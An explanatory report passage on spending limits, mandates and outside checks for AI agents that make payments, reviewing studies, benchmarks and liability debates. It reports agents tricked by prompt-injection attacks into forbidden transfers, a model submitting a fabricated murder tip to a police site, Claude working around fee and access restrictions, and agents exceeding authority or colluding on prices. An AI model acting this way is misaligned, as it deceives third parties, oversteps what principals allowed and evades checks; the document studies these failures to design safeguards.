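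The sixth check tests whether the delegate has paid anyone under the policy, not whether it has paid this recipient before. After the principal approves one payment, the delegate can therefore pay the other nine approved recipients for the first time without a review.

In AESP, a principal can give her delegate several policies, such as one for routine supplies and another for emergencies. A payment goes through if it satisfies any one of them, so the most generous policy that applies sets the limit. If one policy allows $500 a day and another allows $2,000 for the same kind of payment, the delegate can spend $2,000. AESP also keeps a separate budget for each digital currency, so a limit of $500 a day in each of two dollar stablecoins lets the delegate spend $1,000 a day in total.

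Wang has not yet reported test results. Wang plans to run the checks on 1,000 artificial requests that should fail and 500 legitimate ones designed to comply with the policy. The test can therefore show whether the software applies its rules correctly, but not how often reasonable rules would block useful purchases.

About 50 of the 1,000 bad requests belong to rapid series in which the payments each pass all eight checks but together use up the day's budget within minutes. The published algorithm approves any payment that passes the checks, so it would approve these payments until the budget was gone, although Wang expects suspicious patterns like this to reach the principal for review.

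### Warnings, pauses and blocks at PayPal

An AESP payment either passes or goes to the principal, with no warning that the budget is nearly spent. PayPal uses a more gradual system to limit what it pays for AI models, rather than what AI agents buy in shops. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway that applies these limits. The gateway is software that every request to a model passes through, and more than 12,000 PayPal developers use it.

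An administrator writes rules that specify what happens when a user's spending on certain models reaches a set amount in a day, week or month. One sample rule emails the user at 90% of the monthly limit, then blocks further requests and sends another email at 100%. The block ends automatically when the next month begins.

Another sample rule pauses a user for a set number of hours when the day's spending reaches a threshold. The pause gives someone time to investigate but doesn't cap the day's spending. Each rule can pause a user only once per window, so that a user who returns hours later doesn't face a second pause. Suppose an agent's spending reaches $100 at 9 a.m. and triggers a four-hour pause. The agent can resume at 1 p.m., and this rule won't stop it again that day. An administrator who wants to limit the day's loss also needs a block at, say, $200.

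The block can let users spend somewhat more than the limit. The gateway checks whether the user has reached the limit, not whether the next request would exceed it, and it records the cost only after the model has answered. If a user has spent $99 of $100 and sends ten $2 requests at once, all ten can pass and bring the total to $119. This is tolerable for AI models because nobody knows the exact cost of an answer in advance and most answers are cheap. Reserving the money first is safer for purchases with a known price.

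A block covers only the models named in the rule, so a developer who has used up the budget for an expensive model can continue with a cheaper one. A principal could likewise set separate budgets for categories of purchase, so that an agent that had spent its travel budget could still order printer paper.

PayPal can also test a rule in shadow mode, in which the gateway calculates how much of each limit users have used but blocks nothing. Shadow mode would be a good way to choose a cap for a delegate. The principal could test a limit of $300 a day for a month, see which purchases it would have refused, and raise it if most of them were sensible. Sasidharan and colleagues don't report how much money the gateway's limits have saved.

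### How much legitimate work a budget blocked

*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) measured both the money a budget saved and the requests it blocked. In the experiment, a program repeatedly requested data from a server at $10 per request. The server requested payment, the program paid, and the server returned a single-use token that the program could exchange for the data. The researchers simulated a payment system similar to UPI, so no real money moved.

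They compared three versions of the server. One gave the data away, one charged for it without limits, and one charged for it with a per-transaction limit of $10 and a budget of $100 a day. The table compares the two versions that charged:

| Scenario | Requests | Blocked without limits | Blocked with limits | Spending without limits | Spending with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 40 | 0 | 20 | $200 | $100 |
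| Overspending | 30 | 0 | 10 | $150 | $100 |
| Attempts to reuse a token | 20 | 20 | 20 | $100 | $100 |
| Invalid tokens | 20 | 20 | 20 | $0 | $0 |
| Use of a token before it expires | 10 | 0 | 0 | $50 | $50 |
| Repeated payment requests | 10 | 0 | 0 | $50 | $50 |
| Total | 130 | 40 | 70 | $550 | $400 |

(The request counts cover two trials, while the spending figures match only one.)

The limits reduced spending by 27.3%, from $550 to $400. Of the $150 reduction, $100 came from normal use and only $50 from overspending.

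The 27.3% saving follows from the trial settings. Each normal trial contained 20 requests that cost $200 in total, and the budget allowed $100. A $150 budget would have saved 9.1% on the same workload, and a $200 budget would have saved nothing. The budget therefore worked as designed, but the 27.3% figure can't be used to predict what a budget would save elsewhere.

Uddin and colleagues also report a success rate of 52.8% with the limits on, which they describe in their summary as the rate for legitimate requests. But it is the plain average of the success rates in all six scenarios, including two in which the program was attacking the server and no request should have succeeded. Without those two, 60 of 90 requests (67%) succeeded, and in normal use half succeeded.

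With the limits on, the server blocked 70 requests. Forty were attacks, which it also blocked without the limits. The budget blocked the other 30, of which 20 were normal use by the experiment's own labels.

Even that figure depends on the labels, because the normal and "overspending" requests asked for the same data at the same price. The program sent 20 requests per trial in the normal scenario and 15 in the overspending one, so it spent less when it was labeled as overspending. The experiment doesn't show whether the blocked requests would have been useful.

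Whether the budget was worth having depends on how useful the blocked purchases were. Suppose each piece of data was worth $15 to the principal. Blocking ten normal requests would have saved her $100 but lost her data worth $150, leaving her $50 worse off. If the program was stuck in a loop and buying data it already had, the budget would have saved her $100 and cost her nothing. A better experiment would mix useful purchases with faulty ones and report how many of each the budget blocked.

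The limits blocked some normal requests, but they didn't slow the program down. Normal requests took an average of 87 milliseconds with the limits and 107 without them, presumably because a blocked request ends early.

### Payment rules under attack

Unlike APEX, which tested limits on a simple program, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested them on AI models that people were actively trying to trick. It used 4,371 attacks from a public contest in which participants tried to get an AI agent at a simulated bank to pay someone it shouldn't. Uchibeke then replayed the attacks against 14 models from eight companies.

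The contest had five policy levels:

| Level | Largest payment | Permitted recipients | Additional rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | Anyone | None |
| 2 | $2,500 | Three | None |
| 3 | $500 | One | Daily cap |
| 4 | $1,000 | One | Caps and a required audit code |
| 5 | No payments allowed | None | None |

Uchibeke compared two designs at each level. In the first, the bank carried out any transfer the model requested, so the model's judgement was the only safeguard. In the second, separate software checked each requested transfer against the policy before any money moved. Both designs used the same models and instructions.

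| | Model alone | With the outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs at Levels 2 to 4 | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |
| Test runs at Level 5 | 22,320 | 20,109 |
| Runs with a successful payment, all forbidden | 5,362 | 0 |

At Levels 2 to 4, the check approved 25,453 of the 25,640 transfers that the models requested, so it didn't prevent forbidden payments by blocking everything. The totals for the two designs differ because some planned runs were missing, but the result is much the same for matching runs. In 68,970 pairs of runs with the same model and attack, the models alone made 105 forbidden payments and the models with the check made none.

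Without the check, only 0.18% of runs at Levels 2 to 4 led to a forbidden payment, and five of the 14 models never made one. The attacks came from 790 contest sessions, and a single session accounted for 67 of the 140 forbidden payments, so a different group of attackers could easily have produced a much higher or lower rate. For the same reason, Uchibeke doesn't treat the absence of failures with the check as proof that it can't fail, and puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.38% of sessions.

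The Level 5 figures look far worse for the models, but the test almost guaranteed that. The model was instructed to use the payment tool and assured that a guard would intercept the transfer, but the first design had no guard. The result shows the risk of telling an agent that other software will catch its mistakes, but it doesn't measure how easily attackers can trick the models.

*APort Vault* offers little evidence about velocity limits. The check refused 187 transfers at Levels 2 to 4. Of these, 148 were going to forbidden recipients and only 13 exceeded a limit. Each run was also a single conversation, so the agent probably had little chance to use up a daily cap.

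The study also can't show how often the check would block honest customers, because every conversation came from someone attacking the bank. Not all the approved payments were harmless, either. The check would have allowed a payment to a permitted recipient even if an attacker had tricked the agent into sending it for no good reason.

Level 5 also shows why attempts need a separate cap. Although the policy allowed no payments, the check refused 9,385 transfers in 4,960 runs, an average of nearly two attempts per run.

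Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, and so had an interest in the result. But the main measure is whether money moved to a forbidden recipient, and the bank's records show this without anyone having to make a judgement. Uchibeke has also released the data and scoring code, so others can repeat the count.

### Instructions in the prompt and limits in software

Suppose a user writes "Spend no more than $500 a day" in her AI agent's prompt. The model produces its next action from all the text it reads, which includes this instruction, her other requests, web pages and messages from sellers. It will usually follow the instruction, but nothing in this process forces it to. It may add up its purchases wrongly, start a new session with no record of the old one, or take a later message as permission to spend more.

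A limit enforced outside the model applies later, when the model requests a payment. Separate software checks the amount against the stored total. This software doesn't read the conversation, so nothing a seller or attacker writes there can change the result of the check.

This is why the formulas for the largest possible loss apply to an enforced limit and not to an instruction. With an instruction, the principal can only estimate how often the model will disobey. If it disobeys on one day in 1,000, it can spend all the money or credit in the account that day.

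Heng's experiment with teams of agents found the same difference between a budget the agents could see and one the software enforced. AP2 applies the principle to whole companies. A shop or credential provider may use AI models for much of its work but must check mandates with ordinary code that gives the same answer every time.

For enforcement outside the model, Wang requires the software to read the recipient and amount from the payment it is about to sign, instead of relying on the agent's description. Otherwise, an agent could describe a $5 payment and submit one for $500. The software sends any payment it can't interpret to the principal. The agent also must have no other way to pay, such as a card number saved on a shop's website.

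The policy has to be correct as well. If the principal types $5,000 instead of $500, the software will enforce the $5,000 limit just as reliably. Uchibeke acknowledges that the check in *APort Vault* would also fail if its policy were too broad.

Telling an agent its spending limit helps even when software enforces the limit. An agent that knows it has $60 left can choose a $50 printer cartridge instead of submitting a $70 order that the software will refuse. AESP gives agents a tool for looking up the remaining budget, and PayPal's gateway includes in every response how much of the limit a user has reached. If the agent ignores or misreads the figure, the worst result is a refused order.

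## Harm that stays within a spending limit

A spending limit can be enforced perfectly and still allow a bad purchase. Suppose a company tells its AI agent to renew a contract with its current software supplier for $4,800, under a cap of $5,000 a month. The agent finds a rival that offers a similar service for $4,200 and signs up there instead. The payment is under the cap and seems to save $600. But the company had approved only its current supplier, and now it has to move its data to one that nobody has vetted. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives a similar example of an agent that stays within a card's limit but exceeds its authority.

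A lower cap wouldn't help, because any cap that blocks the $4,200 contract also blocks the $4,800 one the company wanted.

### Purchases nobody wanted

A list of approved suppliers would catch the switch, but other mistakes require more detailed checks. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines someone who gives an agent $5,000 to plan a family holiday. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that drops the checked bags. Every seller delivers what the agent ordered.

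A mandate could include the dates and the number of bags, and software could compare them with the booking. The mandate is less likely to include the distance to the beach, because the family may not think of it until they arrive. Software can check only what the principal wrote down, and the rest depends on the delegate's judgement.

Some harm even lowers spending. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes how one company's purchasing agent could agree with other buyers' agents to cap what they pay suppliers. Such an agreement can break competition law, even though each company would spend less.

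Companies often rely on a second person to catch a wrong payment. PYMNTS reports that 57% of finance chiefs in one survey required two approvals or a confirming call for outgoing payments. When an AI agent buys things overnight, no second person checks its payments unless the company assigns someone to do so.

### The Agent Money Benchmark

The *Agent Money Benchmark*, which the company BlockRun published in November 2026, tested whether agents spend well within a budget. It gave 12 AI models the same 80 payment tasks. In each task, a client set a budget and asked for an expense report and an answer that required buying data. The sellers were simulated, but the agents paid them in real stablecoins. Software then compared each payment with the seller's quote, the delivered data and the report.

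The tasks fell into three groups: 27 on calculation and accounting, 27 on buying data within a tight budget, and 26 with dishonest sellers. The table shows the results for six of the models.

| Model | Budget tasks passed (of 27) | Dishonest-seller tasks passed (of 26) | Tasks with a payment or budget error (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27 | 26 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27 | 25 | 0 |
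| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27 | 20 | 4 |
| Beam 1.0 | 23 | 16 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 | 7 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20 | 2 | 26 |

Seven of the 12 models passed every budget task. Those seven each passed between 7 and 26 of the dishonest-seller tasks, so an agent's ability to keep to a budget is a poor guide to whether it will pay a bad charge.

The researchers recorded 141 occasions on which a seller's trap worked, including 52 repeat charges and 60 quotes above the seller's list price. Repeat charges worked in 48% of encounters, compared with 17% for high quotes.

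One task shows why a tighter budget doesn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each had a budget of 2.4 cents and had already spent 1.2 cents on 12 purchases. A seller then asked both to pay again for the same company filing. Opus refused and bought the filing from another seller for one cent, bringing its total to 2.2 cents. Sonnet paid the repeat charge of a tenth of a cent and finished at 1.3 cents. A budget of 1.5 cents would have blocked Opus's purchase from the other seller but allowed Sonnet's repeat payment.

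Sonnet paid in all nine of its encounters with this trap, and Opus refused in all nine of its own. Sonnet's choice was cheaper, so a client who cared only about this bill might prefer it, but a seller who gets paid twice for one item has good reason to ask for a third payment.

Agents can also waste money on honest sellers. In a separate set of research questions, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each spent three cents on three web searches to answer the same question about investment yields. Sol's answer scored 100 out of 100 and Luna's scored zero. The budget covered only the data. Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of less than one cent per question on data and $2.20 on running the model, so the budget applied to about 0.3% of the total cost.

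The benchmark used tiny budgets and ran each model once per task, so small differences between models mean little. BlockRun also ran the models through a gateway it operates. But the gap between passing 26 tasks and passing two is far too large to be chance, and anyone can verify a duplicate payment from the payment record.

### Receipt and price checks

The benchmark recommends checking receipts and prices before payment. The principal's payment software could do this in four steps:

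1. Identify the seller, the item and the order or billing period that the payment is for.
2. Search past receipts for the same combination, and refuse the payment if the delegate has already paid.
3. Compare the quote, including fees, with the listed price, and refuse it if it is higher.
4. Apply the spending limit and reserve the money.

Suppose a web-hosting company lists its service at $80 a month and sends the delegate the July bill six times. A cap of $500 a day allows all six payments, which total $480, but the receipt check allows only one. If the August bill is $95, the price check blocks the payment, even though the extra $15 is small compared with the cap.

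If both checks had worked perfectly in the benchmark, they would have prevented 112 of the 141 losses to traps. The other 29 included cases in which the agent accepted the wrong data. The benchmark didn't test such checks, though, and sellers would adapt to them. A dishonest seller could raise the list price along with the quote, or sell the same file under a new name. Comparing the price with other sellers' prices, or with what the delegate paid last time, would help detect an inflated list price.

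The receipt check can also block legitimate purchases. An office that buys the same printer paper every month produces receipts that look like duplicates. To tell these purchases apart, the check needs an order number or billing period. This should come from the principal's own records, because a dishonest seller can invent a new invoice number.

### Refunds and the review interval

A bad purchase does less harm if the principal can undo it. If her delegate buys the wrong printer, she can return it, and she may be able to dispute the card charge if the shop refuses a refund it owes her. She has fewer options if the delegate paid in stablecoins, because nobody can reverse a settled transfer without the seller's help.

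An agent can also make a bad choice by using a payment method that costs less. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a US trade group for retail banks, warns that agents looking for lower prices may use new payment systems with fewer protections than cards. Suppose a seller takes $2 off a $100 order for payment in stablecoins. If 3% of such orders go wrong and a card dispute would have recovered the money, the agent gives up protection worth an average of $3 per order to save $2.

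A principal could set a smaller limit for purchases she can't undo. If her agent can spend $500 a day, but at most $100 of that on nonrefundable items, she can permanently lose no more than $100 a day, though she may have to return everything else it bought. Wagman suggests a stricter rule for the mandate: "nothing nonrefundable without asking me."

Refunds protect her only if she reviews purchases while she can still return them. If a shop accepts returns for 14 days and she reviews purchases weekly, she can send back anything. If she reviews them every 30 days, a purchase from the first two weeks is too old to return. The review interval therefore has to be shorter than the shortest return period she relies on, however small the cap.

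### Who pays when a delegate exceeds its instructions

US law limits what a cardholder loses to a thief. The Consumer Bankers Association explains that for debit cards and bank transfers, the limit is $50 if she reports the theft within two days of discovering it and $500 if she reports it within 60 days. After that there is no limit. For credit cards the limit is $50, and the card networks voluntarily reduce it to zero.

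These protections may not cover a delegate's mistakes. If a customer gives her debit card to someone who spends more than she agreed to, she may have to pay for everything that person spends before she tells the bank that the person may no longer use the card. The credit card rule doesn't cover payments by anyone with "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card. It is unclear whether either exception applies when the customer gives her card details to software. The software can't bear the loss, because no one can hold an AI agent legally responsible under US law, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out.

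Banks say the rules are unsettled but expect customers to come to them anyway. Mike Lozanoff, who runs merchant services at JPMorgan Chase, said it wasn't clear who would have to fix a purchase that an agent made up, according to TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues*. The Consumer Bankers Association thinks new legislation is unlikely in the short term and suggests private rules that would bind AI developers, merchants and banks.

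Card networks have dealt with fraud first. Reshmi Suresh of the payment processor Worldpay writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that the issuer generally bears the loss from fraud if the agent and its payment token were properly authenticated. American Express also promises to back purchases its cardholders make through registered agents. But the networks have no clear rule for an agent that misunderstood its instructions.

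A New York enforcement attorney took the consumer's side, saying that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America took part in the bankers' symposium behind the white paper, but the symposium's rules kept participants' comments anonymous. Some participants doubted that many consumers would sue over small losses, since legal costs are high and most online services restrict class actions.

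Fraud and risk managers also disagree about who is responsible when an agent's transaction goes wrong. In a survey by Darwinium, a fraud-prevention company, 39% held the AI provider responsible, 20% the customer, 14% the merchant and 11% the bank (Digital Transactions, 2026).

Wagman proposes assigning the loss to whoever could most easily have prevented it. The card industry did something similar when it introduced chip cards and made whichever party hadn't adopted them pay for certain counterfeit fraud. The *Agent Money Benchmark* suggests that the AI provider is often the party best able to prevent repeat charges, since Opus and Sonnet come from the same company and received the same instructions, but one refused every repeat charge and the other paid them all. A principal who wrote "buy a good laptop" and dislikes the one she got has a weaker case for making someone else bear the loss,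 because she could have prevented the mistake by adding one sentence.

Making the provider pay for everything would also invite false claims. Suresh warns merchants about customers who regret a purchase and blame the agent. A signed mandate is useful evidence in such a dispute. It helps the merchant if it permits any laptop under $500, and the customer if it names a specific model and the delegate bought another.

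Until these rules are settled, anyone who uses an agent should set its spending limit as if they will bear the full cost of its mistakes. OpenAI avoids part of the problem for now because ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, requires the user to approve every purchase. Wagman expects that safeguard to disappear, since an agent that needs approval for everything does little more than speed up checkout.

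### Actions with no price

Delegates also send messages, accept contracts and delete files. These actions often cost nothing to perform, so a spending counter stays at zero however much damage they do.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form and wrote that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes the tip as an invented eyewitness account.

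The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them, 81 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* gives the date they were told as 7 October.

Even a limit of one form a year would have allowed this tip. If a faulty model had kept sending tips unnoticed for 81 days, a limit of one per rolling 24 hours would still have helped by holding the number to 81 instead of thousands. But a single false tip that reached detectives could have sent them after an innocent person or misled a grieving family. Only a limit of zero, meaning a ban or a requirement to ask first, would have prevented that.

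The tip was one of several incidents that Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts into four categories. One category covers Claude working around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. An agent that gets around a fee spends less than one that pays it, so here too the worse behaviour lowers the spending total. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

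### Limits on irreversible actions, new counterparties and commitments

A principal could count something other than money. Three units seem useful, and each catches different problems:

| What the limit counts | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions | Nonrefundable bookings, sent messages, permanent deletions | Refundable mistakes that nobody reviews in time |
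| New counterparties | The unapproved supplier, the police form, a seller with a lookalike name | Repeat charges from a seller the delegate already uses |
| Total committed liability | Trials that turn into subscriptions, long contracts | Harm that no contract puts a price on |

Counting irreversible actions requires a list of them, and someone other than the delegate should decide what belongs on it. Counting deleted files and email recipients gives a better measure than counting commands and emails, because one command can delete a single file or a million, and one email can go to a colleague or to every customer.

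Making an action reversible is often easier than rationing it. If deleted files stay in a recovery folder for 30 days, a principal who reviews weekly can restore them. Outgoing emails can be held for an hour, but she can stop one only if she reads the queue within that hour.

A limit on new counterparties is easier to enforce, because the software can compare each recipient with a list of past ones. It should compare account numbers or web addresses instead of names, which a fraudster can imitate. This limit would have caught the tip on the first attempt if the model had needed approval to contact anyone new. But it would constantly interrupt a delegate looking for the cheapest seller of each of 50 different parts. The principal could instead allow five new sellers a day with a maximum of $40 each, which would put up to $200 a day at risk with unvetted sellers.

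### A free trial that costs $1,200

Total committed liability is everything the principal will have to pay under existing agreements if nobody cancels them. It can be far larger than what she has paid so far.

Suppose a delegate needs to edit a video and signs up on 1 April for a free trial of some software. The trial lasts until 30 April and then becomes a one-year contract at $100 a month, with the first payment on 1 May and no right to cancel. The delegate's spending limit is $500 per rolling 24 hours.

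| Date | Paid so far | Still owed if she cancels that day | Still owed if nobody cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April, after sign-up | $0 | $0 | $1,200 |
| 30 April | $0 | $0 | $1,200 |
| 1 May, after the first payment | $100 | $1,100 | $1,100 |
| 1 August, after the fourth payment | $400 | $800 | $800 |

The spending limit never triggers, because the sign-up is free and each later payment is only $100. If the delegate signed up for ten such trials in one afternoon, it would commit her to $12,000 while the spending counter still showed zero.

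She may be bound by the terms even if she never read them. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that, under a model law nearly every US state has adopted, two parties' software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. As with the Amazon cloud bill, refusing a $1,200 charge on 1 May wouldn't by itself cancel the debt.

A limit on commitments applies to the total she would owe if nothing were cancelled. When the delegate tries to sign up, the software adds $1,200 to that total. If the limit is $1,000, the software refuses or asks her. If the limit is higher and the delegate goes ahead, the $1,200 counts against the limit until the software has proof of cancellation or she has paid it off.

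This means that four trials would use up a $5,000 limit, even if the delegate cancelled every one on time. The principal could let the software count only the cost of cancelling, which is zero during April, but then she is relying on someone to cancel. Her reviews also have to come early enough. If she reviews on the first of each month and the delegate signs up just after her April review, her next review is on 1 May, when cancelling is no longer free.

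The software also has to find the $1,200 in the terms, and some contracts contain no such figure. A promise to cover another company's legal costs, for example, may have no upper limit. The software can't reserve an unknown amount, so it should send a contract like that to the principal.

### When limiting the damage is enough

A defender of spending limits could reply that a velocity limit only needs to keep the damage tolerable, and that mandates, receipt checks and human reviews are for checking whether a purchase makes sense.

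That is a good reply for ordinary shopping. The principal doesn't need to foresee that the agent might buy the wrong printer or pay an invoice twice, because the worst-case loss formulas apply to foolish purchases as well as fraudulent ones, provided the only harm is lost money.

The reply also assumes that the other controls exist and have the information they need. As PYMNTS notes, a bank may know what an agent spent without knowing what the shopper authorised. The bank can then enforce the cap, but the shopper's wallet or another company that has her mandate has to check the purpose of the spending.

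For actions other than payments, the same reasoning gives a simple test. If L is the most harm the principal can tolerate between reviews and h is the most harm that one action can do, then:

Largest safe number of actions = L / h, rounded down

Suppose she can tolerate $1,000 of harm. If a badly worded email to a colleague costs at most $50 to fix, the delegate can send 20 between reviews. If deleting the customer database would cost $200,000, L / h is 0.005, which rounds down to zero. Any limit that allows even one deletion is too high, so the delegate should have to ask each time or have no access.

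Reducing the harm from each action can raise the limit. If the company has a tested backup that the delegate can't reach, losing the database might cost $400 in staff time, and the limit rises from zero to two. Letting the delegate draft contracts but not sign them has a similar effect, because an unsigned draft doesn't commit the company to anything.

Sometimes nobody can sensibly estimate h. A false statement to the police, a leaked medical record or a message that ends a business relationship can each do lasting harm the first time. The delegate may rarely need to take actions that risk such harm, so requiring approval for each one would take little of the principal's time and wouldn't interrupt the delegate's everyday work.
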